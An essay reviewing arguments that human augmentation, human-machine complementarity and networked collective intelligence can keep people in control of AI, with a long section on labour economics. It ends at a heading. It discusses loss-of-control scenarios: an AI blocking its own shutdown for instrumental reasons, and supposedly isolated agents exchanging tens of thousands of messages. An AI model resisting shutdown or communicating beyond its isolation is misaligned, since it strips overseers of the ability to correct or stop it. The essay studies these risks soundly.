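# Whether human augmentation and complementarity can keep people in control of advancing AI

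## What it would mean for people to stay in control

Human augmentation means raising what a person can do, through tools, brain interfaces, drugs or genetics. Complementarity is, loosely, the idea that people and machines achieve more together than apart because they are good at different things. Both ideas date from the early decades of computing. Writers have used both to answer the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people would end up in charge of them. They argue, roughly, that even if machines overtake any single person at most tasks, people can keep directing the machines by sharing the work with them, pooling their intelligence or improving themselves. Critics reply that this assumes human abilities will improve fast enough.

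The British statistician Irving John Good gave the classic statement of the worry in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Yet his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that somebody would do so within the twentieth century.

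He called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Gizmodo). An earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), said the choice between utopia and extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem. It advised people to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, and left the rest to the machines.

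*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version of the worry, in which a growing workforce of AI systems, rather than a single machine, improves its own successors faster than society can adapt. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote it with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. They call the impacts uncertain. For example, AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would leave more time to respond.

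### Three routes by which people might keep up

One route is to divide the work, with people and machines each doing what they do better. Even Good gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy and people the advantage in imagination. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had already proposed such a division in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. In 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent it hunting for data, converting figures and plotting graphs, all of which a machine could take over. People would also deal with the rare situations that no program covered. In diagnosis and pattern-matching, the computer would do what it could but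 hold "a clearly secondary status".

Licklider did not expect this to last. He wrote that people would supply the goals "at least in the early years", and conceded that machines alone would do the thinking in the distant future. He guessed that the fruitful partnership before then would last fifteen years, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He had also seen labour divided badly between people and machines. In some large computer-centred control systems of his day, he wrote, the remaining operators were "there more to help than to be helped", and mainly did the jobs that had proved impractical to automate.

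Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to augment individuals. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) aimed to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He doubted that a lack of raw intelligence held people back, and sought to improve the whole system of a trained person together with artifacts, language and methods. To show how much depends on tools, he fastened a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing was slower, larger and less precise, and he asked how civilisation would have matured if people had never had anything better.

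Engelbart's research strategy contained a feedback loop in which researchers would go for the quickest gains first, starting with tools for computer programmers, then use their added effectiveness to make further gains. This is Good's loop with a person inside it. The person keeps the loop under human direction. Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, describes the system's work as "subject to human motivation, purpose, and will". But the person probably also limits the loop's speed, since by Engelbart's account the mind advances by small steps and deals with the world through limited sensory and motor channels. Brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain to a computer by reading signals from it or writing signals to it, are an attempt to widen those channels, while drugs and genetic selection aim to improve the brain itself.

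Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, presents the two pioneers as rivals, with Licklider treating the computer as a colleague and Engelbart as a tool. The contrast is useful but slightly too simple. Tong calls Licklider's partnership co-equal, but Licklider expected the human to set all the goals and the machine to eventually surpass its human partner.

The remaining route, which Licklider and Engelbart both anticipated, is to link human minds in networks. Licklider pictured "thinking centers" joined by fast communication lines. Engelbart expected his methods to change groups more than individuals. In his fictional demonstration, a researcher reports that three people on linked workstations were perhaps ten times as effective as three people without them, though nobody had measured this. The roboticist Tony Prescott now argues that a machine can only be fairly compared with the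 combined ability of connected people and their tools, including AI, which he calls enhanced collective intelligence.

### A doctor and a diagnostic system

Each of these routes is an argument for human ability, but ability alone does not give people control. Suppose a doctor works with hospital software that reads scans. She might improve the diagnosis, earn money for her part in it, and have the power to overrule the software. These three things don't always go together, though people often talk as if they did.

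People can improve an AI system's results without being paid or having any control over how those results are used. For example, a retired radiologist might mark up scans without pay. The software combines her marks with its own estimate and catches more tumours as a result, but it sends its diagnosis straight to the surgeon, so she has no way to stop an operation.

A hospital might employ a doctor whose signature the law requires on every report, even though the software is just as accurate without her. If the hospital disciplines doctors who depart from the software's results, her licence is still worth money, but her judgment has no effect on the reports.

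A person can also have the final say and make the results worse. An unpaid member of a review board, for example, might have the power to overturn any diagnosis and overturn more correct ones than wrong ones. This case is awkward for anyone who hopes to base human control on human usefulness, because her authority harms patients and gives the hospital and its insurers a reason to take it away.

So evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the others. A finding that doctors diagnose better with AI than without it does not show who decides when a doctor disagrees with the software. Radiologists' pay could rise even if their role has shrunk to signing off on the software's conclusions.

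### Control and oversight

People control an AI system when they can set its goals, notice when it does not follow them, and correct or stop it. An override button gives them only part of this control. Suppose a doctor can override software that flags possible tumours on scans. If the vendor chose how many needless biopsies to accept for each extra tumour found, she can reverse individual verdicts but did not set the software's goal. The button is also of little use if she cannot tell which verdicts are wrong, or has only forty seconds for each scan.

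Oversight is narrower than control. It means checking, correcting or approving what an AI system does, and people can keep doing it as a routine after they have lost control. Chan and colleagues see this danger in AI research itself, where people could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find faults as they do less of the work.

People may also have control at one scale but not another. A hospital or a regulator may be able to withdraw a system that no individual doctor can overrule. Conversely, every doctor may be able to override the software while the hospital cannot switch it off, because it no longer employs enough people who can read scans.

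### Two meanings of complementarity

In experiments on people working with AI, team complementarity, or synergy, means that the two together score higher than either one alone. Suppose a doctor alone reads 80 out of 100 scans correctly and the software alone reads 90. If they get 86 right together, the team has done better than the doctor but worse than the software. It would need to get more than 90 right to show complementarity.

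Most studies of people working with AI cannot show whether the team does better than both the person and the AI would alone, because they don't measure the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of those comparisons included that measurement. On average, the teams did better than humans working alone. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the teams did worse on average than whichever was better, the human or the AI.

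Vaccaro and colleagues call the gain over the unaided person "human augmentation", as did an earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). The term could be confused with Engelbart's programme. A team's score can rise even if its human member has learned nothing and can do no more than before without the software, so "improvement over the human alone" is less likely to mislead.

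In economics, two inputs are complements when having more of one raises demand for the other, and substitutes when one takes the other's place. Software and doctors are complements if cheap software leads hospitals to scan many more people and every tumour found needs a doctor to treat it. They are substitutes if hospitals buy more software and hire fewer doctors to read scans. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another in production.

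Either meaning can hold without the other. Software that reads scans better alone than with a doctor may still raise the demand for doctors, because patients need doctors for the treatment that follows. A team of doctors and software that has synergy may need only a minute of a doctor's time for every hundred scans, so the hospital can manage with far fewer doctors. Neither meaning implies that people can overrule the AI.

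### Relative capability growth

All three routes depend on relative capability growth, which is how fast machine ability rises compared with the ability of people, including people with better tools or networks. If human ability H and machine ability M grow at continuous yearly rates h and m, the ratio M/H grows at the rate m − h. A one-time increase in H, however large, lowers the ratio when it happens but doesn't change how fast the ratio grows afterward. To keep pace, people need a higher h or a lower m.

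*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how long a person would need to do the software and research tasks that leading models can complete. That time has doubled every four to seven months. If human ability were on the same scale, a one-off doubling would offset four to seven months of AI progress, and an eightfold gain would offset 12 to 21 months.

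The lack of a common scale for human and AI progress weakens nearly every argument about keeping pace. A model that completes tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as capable, and nobody has a unit for comparing a better-connected profession with a better model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds no agreed measure even for the narrower question of how far AI has automated AI research.

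A rougher comparison uses the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems could do all of AI research, the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated research workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They also list frictions that could slow this growth, including diminishing returns, shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation, and the time needed for training runs.

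To stay in control, people may also need processes slower than problem-solving to keep up with AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that self-improving AI could speed up relative to safety research, to deliberation inside the company that builds it, and to society's capacity to understand and respond. Giving individuals better tools may not speed up these processes enough, just as a doctor with excellent software still has to wait for an ethics committee to decide.

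### What different kinds of evidence can show

A conceptual argument can show that a conclusion does not follow. The example of the retired radiologist is enough to prove that a person can improve a result without having a say in it. But the example is invented, so it is not evidence of how often hospitals work that way.

A formal model goes further by deriving what must happen if its assumptions hold. Chan and colleagues use a quantity r, the returns to research effort, to ask what happens after AI systems take over AI research entirely. If r is below 1, progress fades; at 1, it continues at the same rate; above 1, it accelerates. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and calculate that at such values the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The tenfold figure depends on the assumptions that r stays at those levels and that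 no other bottleneck appears.

Controlled experiments can establish cause because the researcher decides who gets the AI. But each experiment tests a single generation of systems, and a newer one is often available by the time the study has passed peer review. Vaccaro and colleagues built a review that updates itself partly for this reason. Its studies of generative AI hardly overlap with those in the 2024 review, which covered mostly older kinds of AI. Yet both reviews find that human-AI teams do better than the human alone but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever is better. This makes the pattern less likely to be specific to one generation of AI, though two generations are a small sample.

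Records over time, by contrast, are better at showing trends than explaining them. METR's measurements of successive models show which way ability is moving and how fast, but not what drives the trend or when it will change. Employment records have the same limit. If radiologists' employment fell after hospitals bought diagnostic software, the software might be the cause, or the hospitals might have been short of money that year.

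Trials of augmentation share the limits of other experiments, and a single trial can measure only the level of human ability. A trial of a brain implant, for example, can show what one device does for the people who received it. Measuring how quickly that level could rise, and for how many people, would take a series of trials over many years, and AI systems would also change in that time.

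## The argument that humanity's networked intelligence will keep pace

Prescott (2013), in *The AI Singularity and Runaway Human Intelligence*, set out the case for enhanced collective intelligence in three pages. He was answering the fear of a "singularity", a point beyond which AI would go on improving itself without human help. He accepted that machines might soon surpass an unaided human brain in many respects, but thought the brain was the wrong thing to compare them with. His argument has six premises:

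1. Writers on the singularity, such as the philosopher David Chalmers, typically compare AI with an average person. Many of them seem to mean that person's "raw brain power", which has changed little in about 100,000 years.
2. A better comparison is with the whole species and its tools, because people think with the help of writing, computers and one another. This total is enhanced collective intelligence, or ECI.
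3. ECI feeds on itself. Science and culture have produced a larger, longer-lived and better-educated population, which produces more science and culture, with no obvious ceiling.
4. AI is one of humanity's tools, so each advance in AI is also an advance for the culture that made it. In Prescott's shorthand, "AI+ implies ECI+", where AI+ is a machine slightly more capable than a person.
5. People will go on using AI to make themselves collectively smarter, and AI will not break away from them.
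6. Machines will leave to people what people do well, because there is little economic incentive to copy it.

He concludes that AI as a separate entity is unlikely to overtake humanity, and that what is good for AI will also be good for people.

### The Global Brain

Prescott took the idea of a single worldwide intelligence from Francis Heylighen of the Free University of Brussels. In *The Global Brain as a New Utopia* (2002), Heylighen uses "global brain" to mean the network of all people on the planet and the computers, stores of knowledge and communication links that connect them. He compares it to a nervous system for humanity.

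Heylighen also proposed a way to make the web learn as a brain does. In the brain, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they fire in close succession. Similarly, software would strengthen the link between two web pages, or create one, when a user opened both within a short time. Links that few people followed would eventually disappear. The web would come to reflect what its users knew and wanted, without any of them planning it. Each user would also have a program that followed the strongest links to find pages the user hadn't known how to ask for.

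Heylighen thought this network would need people for its intelligence, since it would draw on their different experiences and points of view. If everybody made the same choices, it would be no smarter than one person. He also thought people could not lose control of it, because its behaviour comes from what they all do and it would cease to exist if they stopped using it.

This is weaker than it sounds, because he also writes that no single person, organisation or computer is in control. A city's drivers could end a traffic jam if they all stayed at home, but no driver can end one alone. The web he describes learned from human clicks, but if software did most of the clicking, the network could carry on after people lost interest.

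### A growing total and a shrinking share

Prescott is right that nobody thinks alone. A physicist with colleagues, a library and a computer can solve problems that no isolated brain could. A machine that outdid any single physicist might still fall short of the whole profession, so the date when machines overtake people could differ by many years depending on the comparison used. Prescott adds in The Conversation that AI can also stretch across multiple machines. A fair comparison would then be between networked people and networked machines.

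His argument instead counts AI as part of the human side. Because ECI includes AI, it can never fall behind AI. But this would be true even if people contributed nothing. A hospital with excellent diagnostic software can diagnose at least as well as the software does, even if all its doctors have left.

The combined ability of people and machines can grow while the human share of it shrinks. If human ability starts at 99 and grows by 2 per cent a year, while machine ability starts at 1 and doubles every year, the human share falls from 99 per cent to less than half in seven years.

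| Years | Human ability | Machine ability | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 99% |
| 5 | 109 | 32 | 141 | 77% |
| 7 | 114 | 128 | 242 | 47% |
| 10 | 121 | 1,024 | 1,145 | 10.5% |

After ten years the total has grown more than elevenfold, and "AI+ implies ECI+" has held throughout. People have become 22 per cent more capable, but they supply only about a tenth of the total. If human ability grew by 10 per cent a year instead, the human share after ten years would still be only about 20 per cent. The decline is hard to see early on. After five years, people still supply more than three-quarters of the total, although machine ability has already multiplied by 32.

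These numbers are invented, and adding them assumes that a unit of machine ability can always replace a unit of human ability. The result changes if both are indispensable. In the extreme case, joint ability is only as great as the lesser of the two, and human ability becomes the limit during the seventh year. From then on, joint ability grows only as fast as human ability, reaching about 121 after ten years.

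A small share of the total also doesn't necessarily mean a loss of control. The owner of a shipping company decides where its ships go without adding anything to the power of their engines. The example shows only that people can fall behind even while the total keeps growing, contrary to Prescott's reassurance.

### Would machines leave people the work they do well?

Another reason Prescott expects people to remain part of the partnership is that he thinks machines will struggle to match many things human brains and bodies do exceptionally well, and that nobody will gain much by making them try. In The Conversation, he points to RoboCup 2013, a football tournament for robots, where the players could pass the ball but their awareness and dexterity were a "very pale imitation" of a person's.

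This conflates how hard a task is to automate with how much there is to gain from automating it. The difficulty was real in 2013, but it can lessen as technology improves. The gain depends largely on what human work costs, and people can be both good at a job and expensive. Most people drive fairly well, yet companies have spent two decades developing self-driving cars. People are also good at translating and writing advertisements. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report substantial job losses among translators and copywriters, though they say that few occupations have suffered this way.

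Prescott compares the partnership to symbiosis in nature, which succeeds because the partners complement each other. That may explain why existing symbioses have lasted, but it doesn't show that partners will keep complementing each other when one changes much faster than the other.

### Access to AI, and networks without people

Counting AI as part of humanity's intelligence also assumes that people can use it. If a company keeps its best model for its own staff, ECI rises by Prescott's definition, but a doctor elsewhere can't diagnose any better than before. Heylighen did consider unequal access, but he expected the wealthiest and best educated to adopt the new technologies first and everyone else to join a little later, because the internet is cheap to install compared with roads or running water. He also expected governments and corporations to lose some of their power over users.

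That was a reasonable hope for an open web, but it fits less well with AI systems that one company owns and can withdraw. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) describes an "Alphabet Global Brain" that might grow out of the services of Google's parent company. People would become nodes in it through their phones, wearable computers or brain implants, exchanging information with the system. They could do so without having any say in how it runs.

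Prescott considers whether AI might split from humanity. He pictures a sneaky and malevolent AI that hides its progress until it can eliminate unnecessary humans, and replies that this "smacks of anthropomorphism" because it assumes AI would share humanity's worst tribal instincts. That answers the scenario in the *Terminator* films, which he mentions, but a split would not require malice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as self-preservation and resources, because these help with almost any goal. A system would not need to be hostile towards people to block its own shutdown for this reason.

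A split could also happen without any single AI planning it. Schneider worries that AI services from different companies could organise themselves into "megasystems" that nobody designed or understands. Techniques for keeping a single AI to its goals might not work on these systems. Her argument and Bostrom's are both theoretical, so they don't show that a split will happen, but they are enough to show that Prescott can't rule one out by pointing to anthropomorphism.

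Machines can also form networks, so people are no longer the only ones who can gain from being connected. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can communicate with one another. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents that launched in January 2026, is weaker evidence. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes its contents as unusually messy and warns that an apparent agent may be a person pretending to be one. The number of messages also does not show how much more the agents could do together than apart.

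### Companies and democracies as superintelligences

More recent writers have based the argument on institutions as well as technology. In a November 2025 talk, the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures can do things that no person can do alone. The Harvard Gazette reported the talk in *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. One of his examples was Kaizen, a Japanese system of factory management in which managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process. The workers used it to improve their own steps without having to understand everything that went into a car.

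Unlike Prescott, Weyl treats the separation of AI from people as a mistake engineers can easily make. He thinks digital systems cut off from people become less useful, and also dangerous because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable. His argument is better read as advice about how to build AI than as a forecast that people will keep pace with it.

Bostrom used the word "superintelligence" more strictly, for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A company does not qualify just because it makes cars better than any individual could. He thought that better networks and organisations might eventually produce a weak form of collective superintelligence, but that they would more likely raise humanity's ability to solve problems gradually. He also applied the idea to machines, since many separate reasoning systems could achieve far more together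 than any of them could alone. Machine components could also be much faster than neurons. He put the peak speed of a neuron at about 200 cycles a second, against about two billion for a microprocessor. Cycle speed does not directly measure speed of thought, but the gap is a reason to doubt that networking will help people more than it helps machines.

Existing institutions are also a mixed precedent for human control. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) points out that no individual member can fully control a corporation or a state. It gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts but did not understand what his accounting system did for the economy. People have still had some leverage over such institutions because the institutions needed their work. Workers can strike, and officials can refuse an order. People would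 have less of this leverage over an institution that relied mostly on AI agents.

Evans and colleagues, all from a research team at Google, argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better brains. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, while writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members could. They expect the next leap to be social too.

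Part of their evidence comes from their own study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before answering. Although the developers had not trained the models to debate, the models' written reasoning looked like an argument between several points of view, with questions, checks and reconciliations. The researchers then prompted and amplified this pattern, and concluded that it explains why such models do better on hard problems.

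If that conclusion holds up, it supports the idea that good reasoning is social. But a single model can apparently hold the discussion by itself, so the participants don't have to be people. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and combine the results. They expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of agents, and they say most of the minds involved will be non-biological. With one trillion agents, people would make up less than 1 per cent of the participants.

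So Evans and colleagues look to institutions, rather than the size of the human contribution, to keep AI in check. AI systems would monitor one another as the branches of a government do. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software for discrimination. Evans and colleagues say that humans remain in the loop, but nothing in the design guarantees it. They compare their institutions to a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. By that logic AI could fill every role, unless a further rule reserved some for people.

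### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor develop the argument further than Prescott did, and they make testable predictions. They think the relevant measure is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People have gained this power through technology rather than biology, and in that sense, they write, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with their pre-technological ancestors.

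They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Those who fear superintelligence are usually pessimistic about this, and concentrate on giving powerful systems goals that suit people.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They allow for exceptions where speed is decisive. In chess, for example, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. But they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. They think chance limits how well anyone can do at many other tasks, and that people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading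 people to act against their own interests.

The qualifications affect how anyone could test these predictions. Some experiments have measured whether a model could persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people often give to charity anyway, so the results are little evidence of whether AI could persuade them to do something dangerous. They also admit that they have not settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as forecasters' overconfidence.

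In the 2026 reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that their claim about people with AI is approximately true by construction, because if the unit is "human + AI", every improvement in AI counts towards the human side. The same problem arises in "AI+ implies ECI+". The reply adds that AI systems can also use tools and absorb other intelligences.

However, the claim isn't quite true by definition, because people who overrule an AI can make its results worse. They could avoid this by always accepting its answer, but then they would add nothing.

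oliviahelens also doubts that machines pull far ahead only where speed matters. In predicting the structure of proteins, by this account, human efforts levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold then reached about 90 per cent. People were stuck well below any limit set by chance, but could not have known it at the time. A forum version of *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be.

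Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that there was no evolutionary pressure for people to become as good as possible at forecasting. He also expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems would overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

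Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that Alexander assumes the biological view of human ability that they reject. They argue that the limit on forecasting is not fixed, since better polls, better training and even research done with AI could improve forecasts. But forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from vast amounts of computation, so they think a trained team with fairly simple tools can reach almost all the accuracy that is possible. This answers the point about evolution, but the prediction only tests human ability while the tools stay simple. If the team could consult the same AI it was competing against, it would be hard to tell from the team's score how much the people had contributed.

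On self-improvement, they reply that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, such as regulation and how slowly organisations change, so an AI system could not remove them by improving its own design. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore base their case for human control mainly on what people allow AI systems to do. They recommend audits, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions, and access to only the resources a task needs. They advise against having a person approve every decision in most cases, because people tend to approve without proper review or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They think market forces will drive most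 of this shift, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using.

That incentive would weaken if AI became so reliable that checking it cost more than the mistakes it prevented. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan's remarks in an interview as describing a future in which chief executives can leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. Such an executive might still have the legal power to overrule the AI but rarely know when to use it.

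## Economic theory: when machines replace labour and when they raise its value

Prescott expected people to keep the work they do well, because having machines copy it would bring in little money. Economists have worked out under what conditions this would happen and what the remaining work would pay. Their models leave out control, but to build them, economists have to specify how fast machines improve or multiply compared with people. Other arguments about whether people can keep up with machines often leave this vague.

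### One worker and a hundred machines

Economists often describe production with a constant-elasticity function, a formula for the output that given amounts of machinery and labour can produce. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

Y = (0.5 × M^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, M is machine input and L is labour. The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, use this function to show how occupations differ. An elasticity below 1 fits an anaesthetist, who needs monitoring equipment during an operation but whom the equipment cannot replace. An elasticity above 1 fits marketing copy, which a chatbot can write in place of a copywriter.

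The function also gives wages, because employers in a competitive market pay about as much as one more unit of labour adds to output, which economists call labour's marginal product. Labour's share of income is this wage multiplied by the amount of labour and divided by total output.

Suppose labour stays at 1 while machine input rises from 1 to 100. At the start, output is 1, labour's marginal product is 0.5 and its share of income is 50 per cent, whatever the elasticity. With 100 units of machine input, the elasticity makes a large difference:

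| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labour's marginal product | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 5 | 43.4 | 1.06 | 2.5% |
| Perfect substitutes | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, labour becomes the scarce input and takes nearly all the income, but output less than doubles, and neither output nor the wage can ever pass 2, however many machines there are. At an elasticity of 5, the wage roughly doubles, while output grows 43-fold and the owners of the machines take almost all of it. With about 2,400 units of machine input, the wage at this elasticity would pass 2, the limit at 0.5. So wages can rise even when labour's share of income is shrinking and production doesn't depend more on workers.

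Adding machines never lowers the wage in this function. Even when machines are perfect substitutes for workers, the wage stays the same, so predicting a fall requires a further assumption.

The model can also include a scarce resource that people and machines both need. Suppose people and machines are perfect substitutes who work on a fixed amount of land, and output is the square root of the land times the square root of the total number of workers, human and machine. With one unit of land and one human worker, raising the number of machines from 1 to 100 cuts labour's marginal product from about 0.35 to 0.05, because each worker has far less land.

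How easily machines replace people still matters. In the land example, more machines lower the wage only if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is above 2. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, finds a similar threshold in a model where firms combine labour with AI and ordinary capital. Yango puts this threshold well above the usual estimates of the elasticity and concludes that better AI will probably raise wages. But estimates of the elasticity can only come from technology that already exists.

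Wages can also fall because machines take over tasks. The elasticity depends partly on what machines can do, so it can change when they become able to do a new job. Suppose there are 100 machines and the elasticity is 0.5, so the worker earns 1.96. If the machines then become able to do everything the worker does, the bottom row of the table applies: output rises from 1.98 to 50.5, but the wage falls to 0.5. *GATE* (2025), which describes a large model of AI automation, keeps the elasticity constant for simplicity but acknowledges that the real relationship will probably change over time.

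### Comparative advantage and a ten-cent wage

Prescott's claim resembles comparative advantage, an older idea that the English economist David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would. Even a producer who is worse at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

Suppose a person can write 1 report or cook 2 meals in an hour, and a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals. The machine is faster at both. But each meal the machine cooks means 5 fewer reports, while each meal the person cooks means only half a report less, so the person has the comparative advantage in meals.

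With ten people and one machine, everyone can gain from trade. Suppose they need 20 meals. If the machine spends its whole hour cooking them, the people can write 10 reports. If the people cook instead, the machine can write 100. The machine's owner would pay up to 5 reports for a meal, because the machine could write that many in the time it takes to cook one. At a price of 2 reports per meal, a person who cooks for an hour earns 4 reports, instead of the 1 they could have written.

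Now suppose that anyone can copy the machine, and that each copy costs 1 dollar an hour to build and run. Competition then drives the price of a report down to 1 cent and the price of a meal to 5 cents. A person can earn 10 cents an hour by cooking or 1 cent by writing reports. Cooking is still the better choice, so comparative advantage still holds. But an hour of cooking now replaces only a tenth of an hour of machine time, so the wage is a tenth of the machine's hourly cost and falls whenever that cost falls.

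Ten cents still buys two meals, as many as the person could cook in an hour. Whether anyone can live on ten cents an hour depends on the prices of things that machines don't make cheaper. If a room costs 10 dollars a day, rent alone would take 100 hours of work a day. The example also treats ingredients as free, although machines might compete with people for farmland or energy.

So the result depends on how fast the supply of machines can grow. A person's work is valuable while machines are scarce, because it frees them for more valuable work. But if anyone can add another machine for a dollar an hour, an hour of a person's work is worth only the fraction of that dollar it saves.

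### The argument over whether AI will make labour worthless

Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, argues that human labour would keep its value even alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can. He points out that workers have received 50 to 60 per cent of all income for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over almost all the tasks people did in 1800. He thinks this is because automation makes people richer, and they spend some of the gain on things that still need labour. Automation also gives each worker more equipment and creates new tasks. The printing press, for example, removed most of the labour of copying, but people then bought so many more books that the number of authors grew.

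Tabarrok accepts that AGI would differ from a machine that does one job, but he argues that workers have faced similar competition before. Over three centuries, population growth, cheaper transport and better communications forced less skilled workers to compete with tens or hundreds of millions of people who were better at everything. Their incomes still rose, because a skilled person who works on an assembly line cannot teach at a university at the same time.

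This precedent supports the example's case of scarce machines better than its case of machines that can be copied. Skilled people take about two decades to raise and educate, and they need food and housing. If companies could have copied a good engineer for a few cents an hour, less skilled workers might have fared much worse. In his follow-up, *What About The Horses?* (2025), Tabarrok reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Matthew Barnett basically accept that labour will not become worthless, but say wages could fall below what a person needs to survive.

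The economics writer Noah Smith argued along similar lines to Tabarrok. He accepted that AI might one day do every job better than people, but thought most people could still have well-paid work, because something such as the supply of chips would limit the number of AI systems, and those systems would be busy with the most valuable jobs. A reply, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, argues that this ignores the quality of the work. A patient would not want a cheap human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a better success rate, and a bad driver can wreck an expensive van. Explaining a job to a person could also take longer than having AI do it, and the available jobs could change faster than people can retrain.

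Smith allows for one case in which people could end up destitute: AI might become so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford food. He expects governments to prevent this by taxing the owners or limiting how much energy AI uses. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out that this is no longer an economic argument, because people would be relying on governments, and therefore on political control, to protect their wages.

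Steven Byrnes's *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025) argues that each side applies one well-tested principle and ignores the other side's. One principle is that a growing workforce finds new productive things to do, so the value of labour holds up in the long run. The other is that when demand for a manufactured product grows, factories make more of it and learn to make it more cheaply. But AGI would be both a workforce and a manufactured product. The first principle implies that the chips, electricity and robots it runs on will stay expensive, which would protect human wages, while the second implies that they will become cheap, which would lower wages.

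Byrnes pictures this as a race between demand and supply. Entrepreneurial AI systems keep finding profitable new work, which raises the demand for AI, while factories keep adding to the supply. The price at any moment depends on which is growing faster. If both principles hold, the economy should grow by well over 100 per cent a year. Byrnes calls the problem a trilemma because this conflicts with a third piece of traditional economic wisdom, that such growth doesn't happen. Anyone who expects ordinary growth has to give up one of the other two principles or doubt that this kind of AGI will exist.

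In a footnote, Byrnes guesses that AGI would cost well under 10 cents an hour to run, based on how much calculation a human brain does. Nobody can check this until such a system exists. He also assumes free markets, the rule of law and no AI takeover, and calls these assumptions highly dubious. Because he assumes these conditions, his model can't be evidence that people will keep control.

One commenter replied to Byrnes that a price is high or low only relative to something else. In a fast-growing economy, human wages could buy more manufactured goods than they do today while shrinking to a tiny fraction of what the owners of capital earn. In the row for an elasticity of 5, for example, the wage doubles while labour's share falls to 2.5 per cent.

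### What happened to horses

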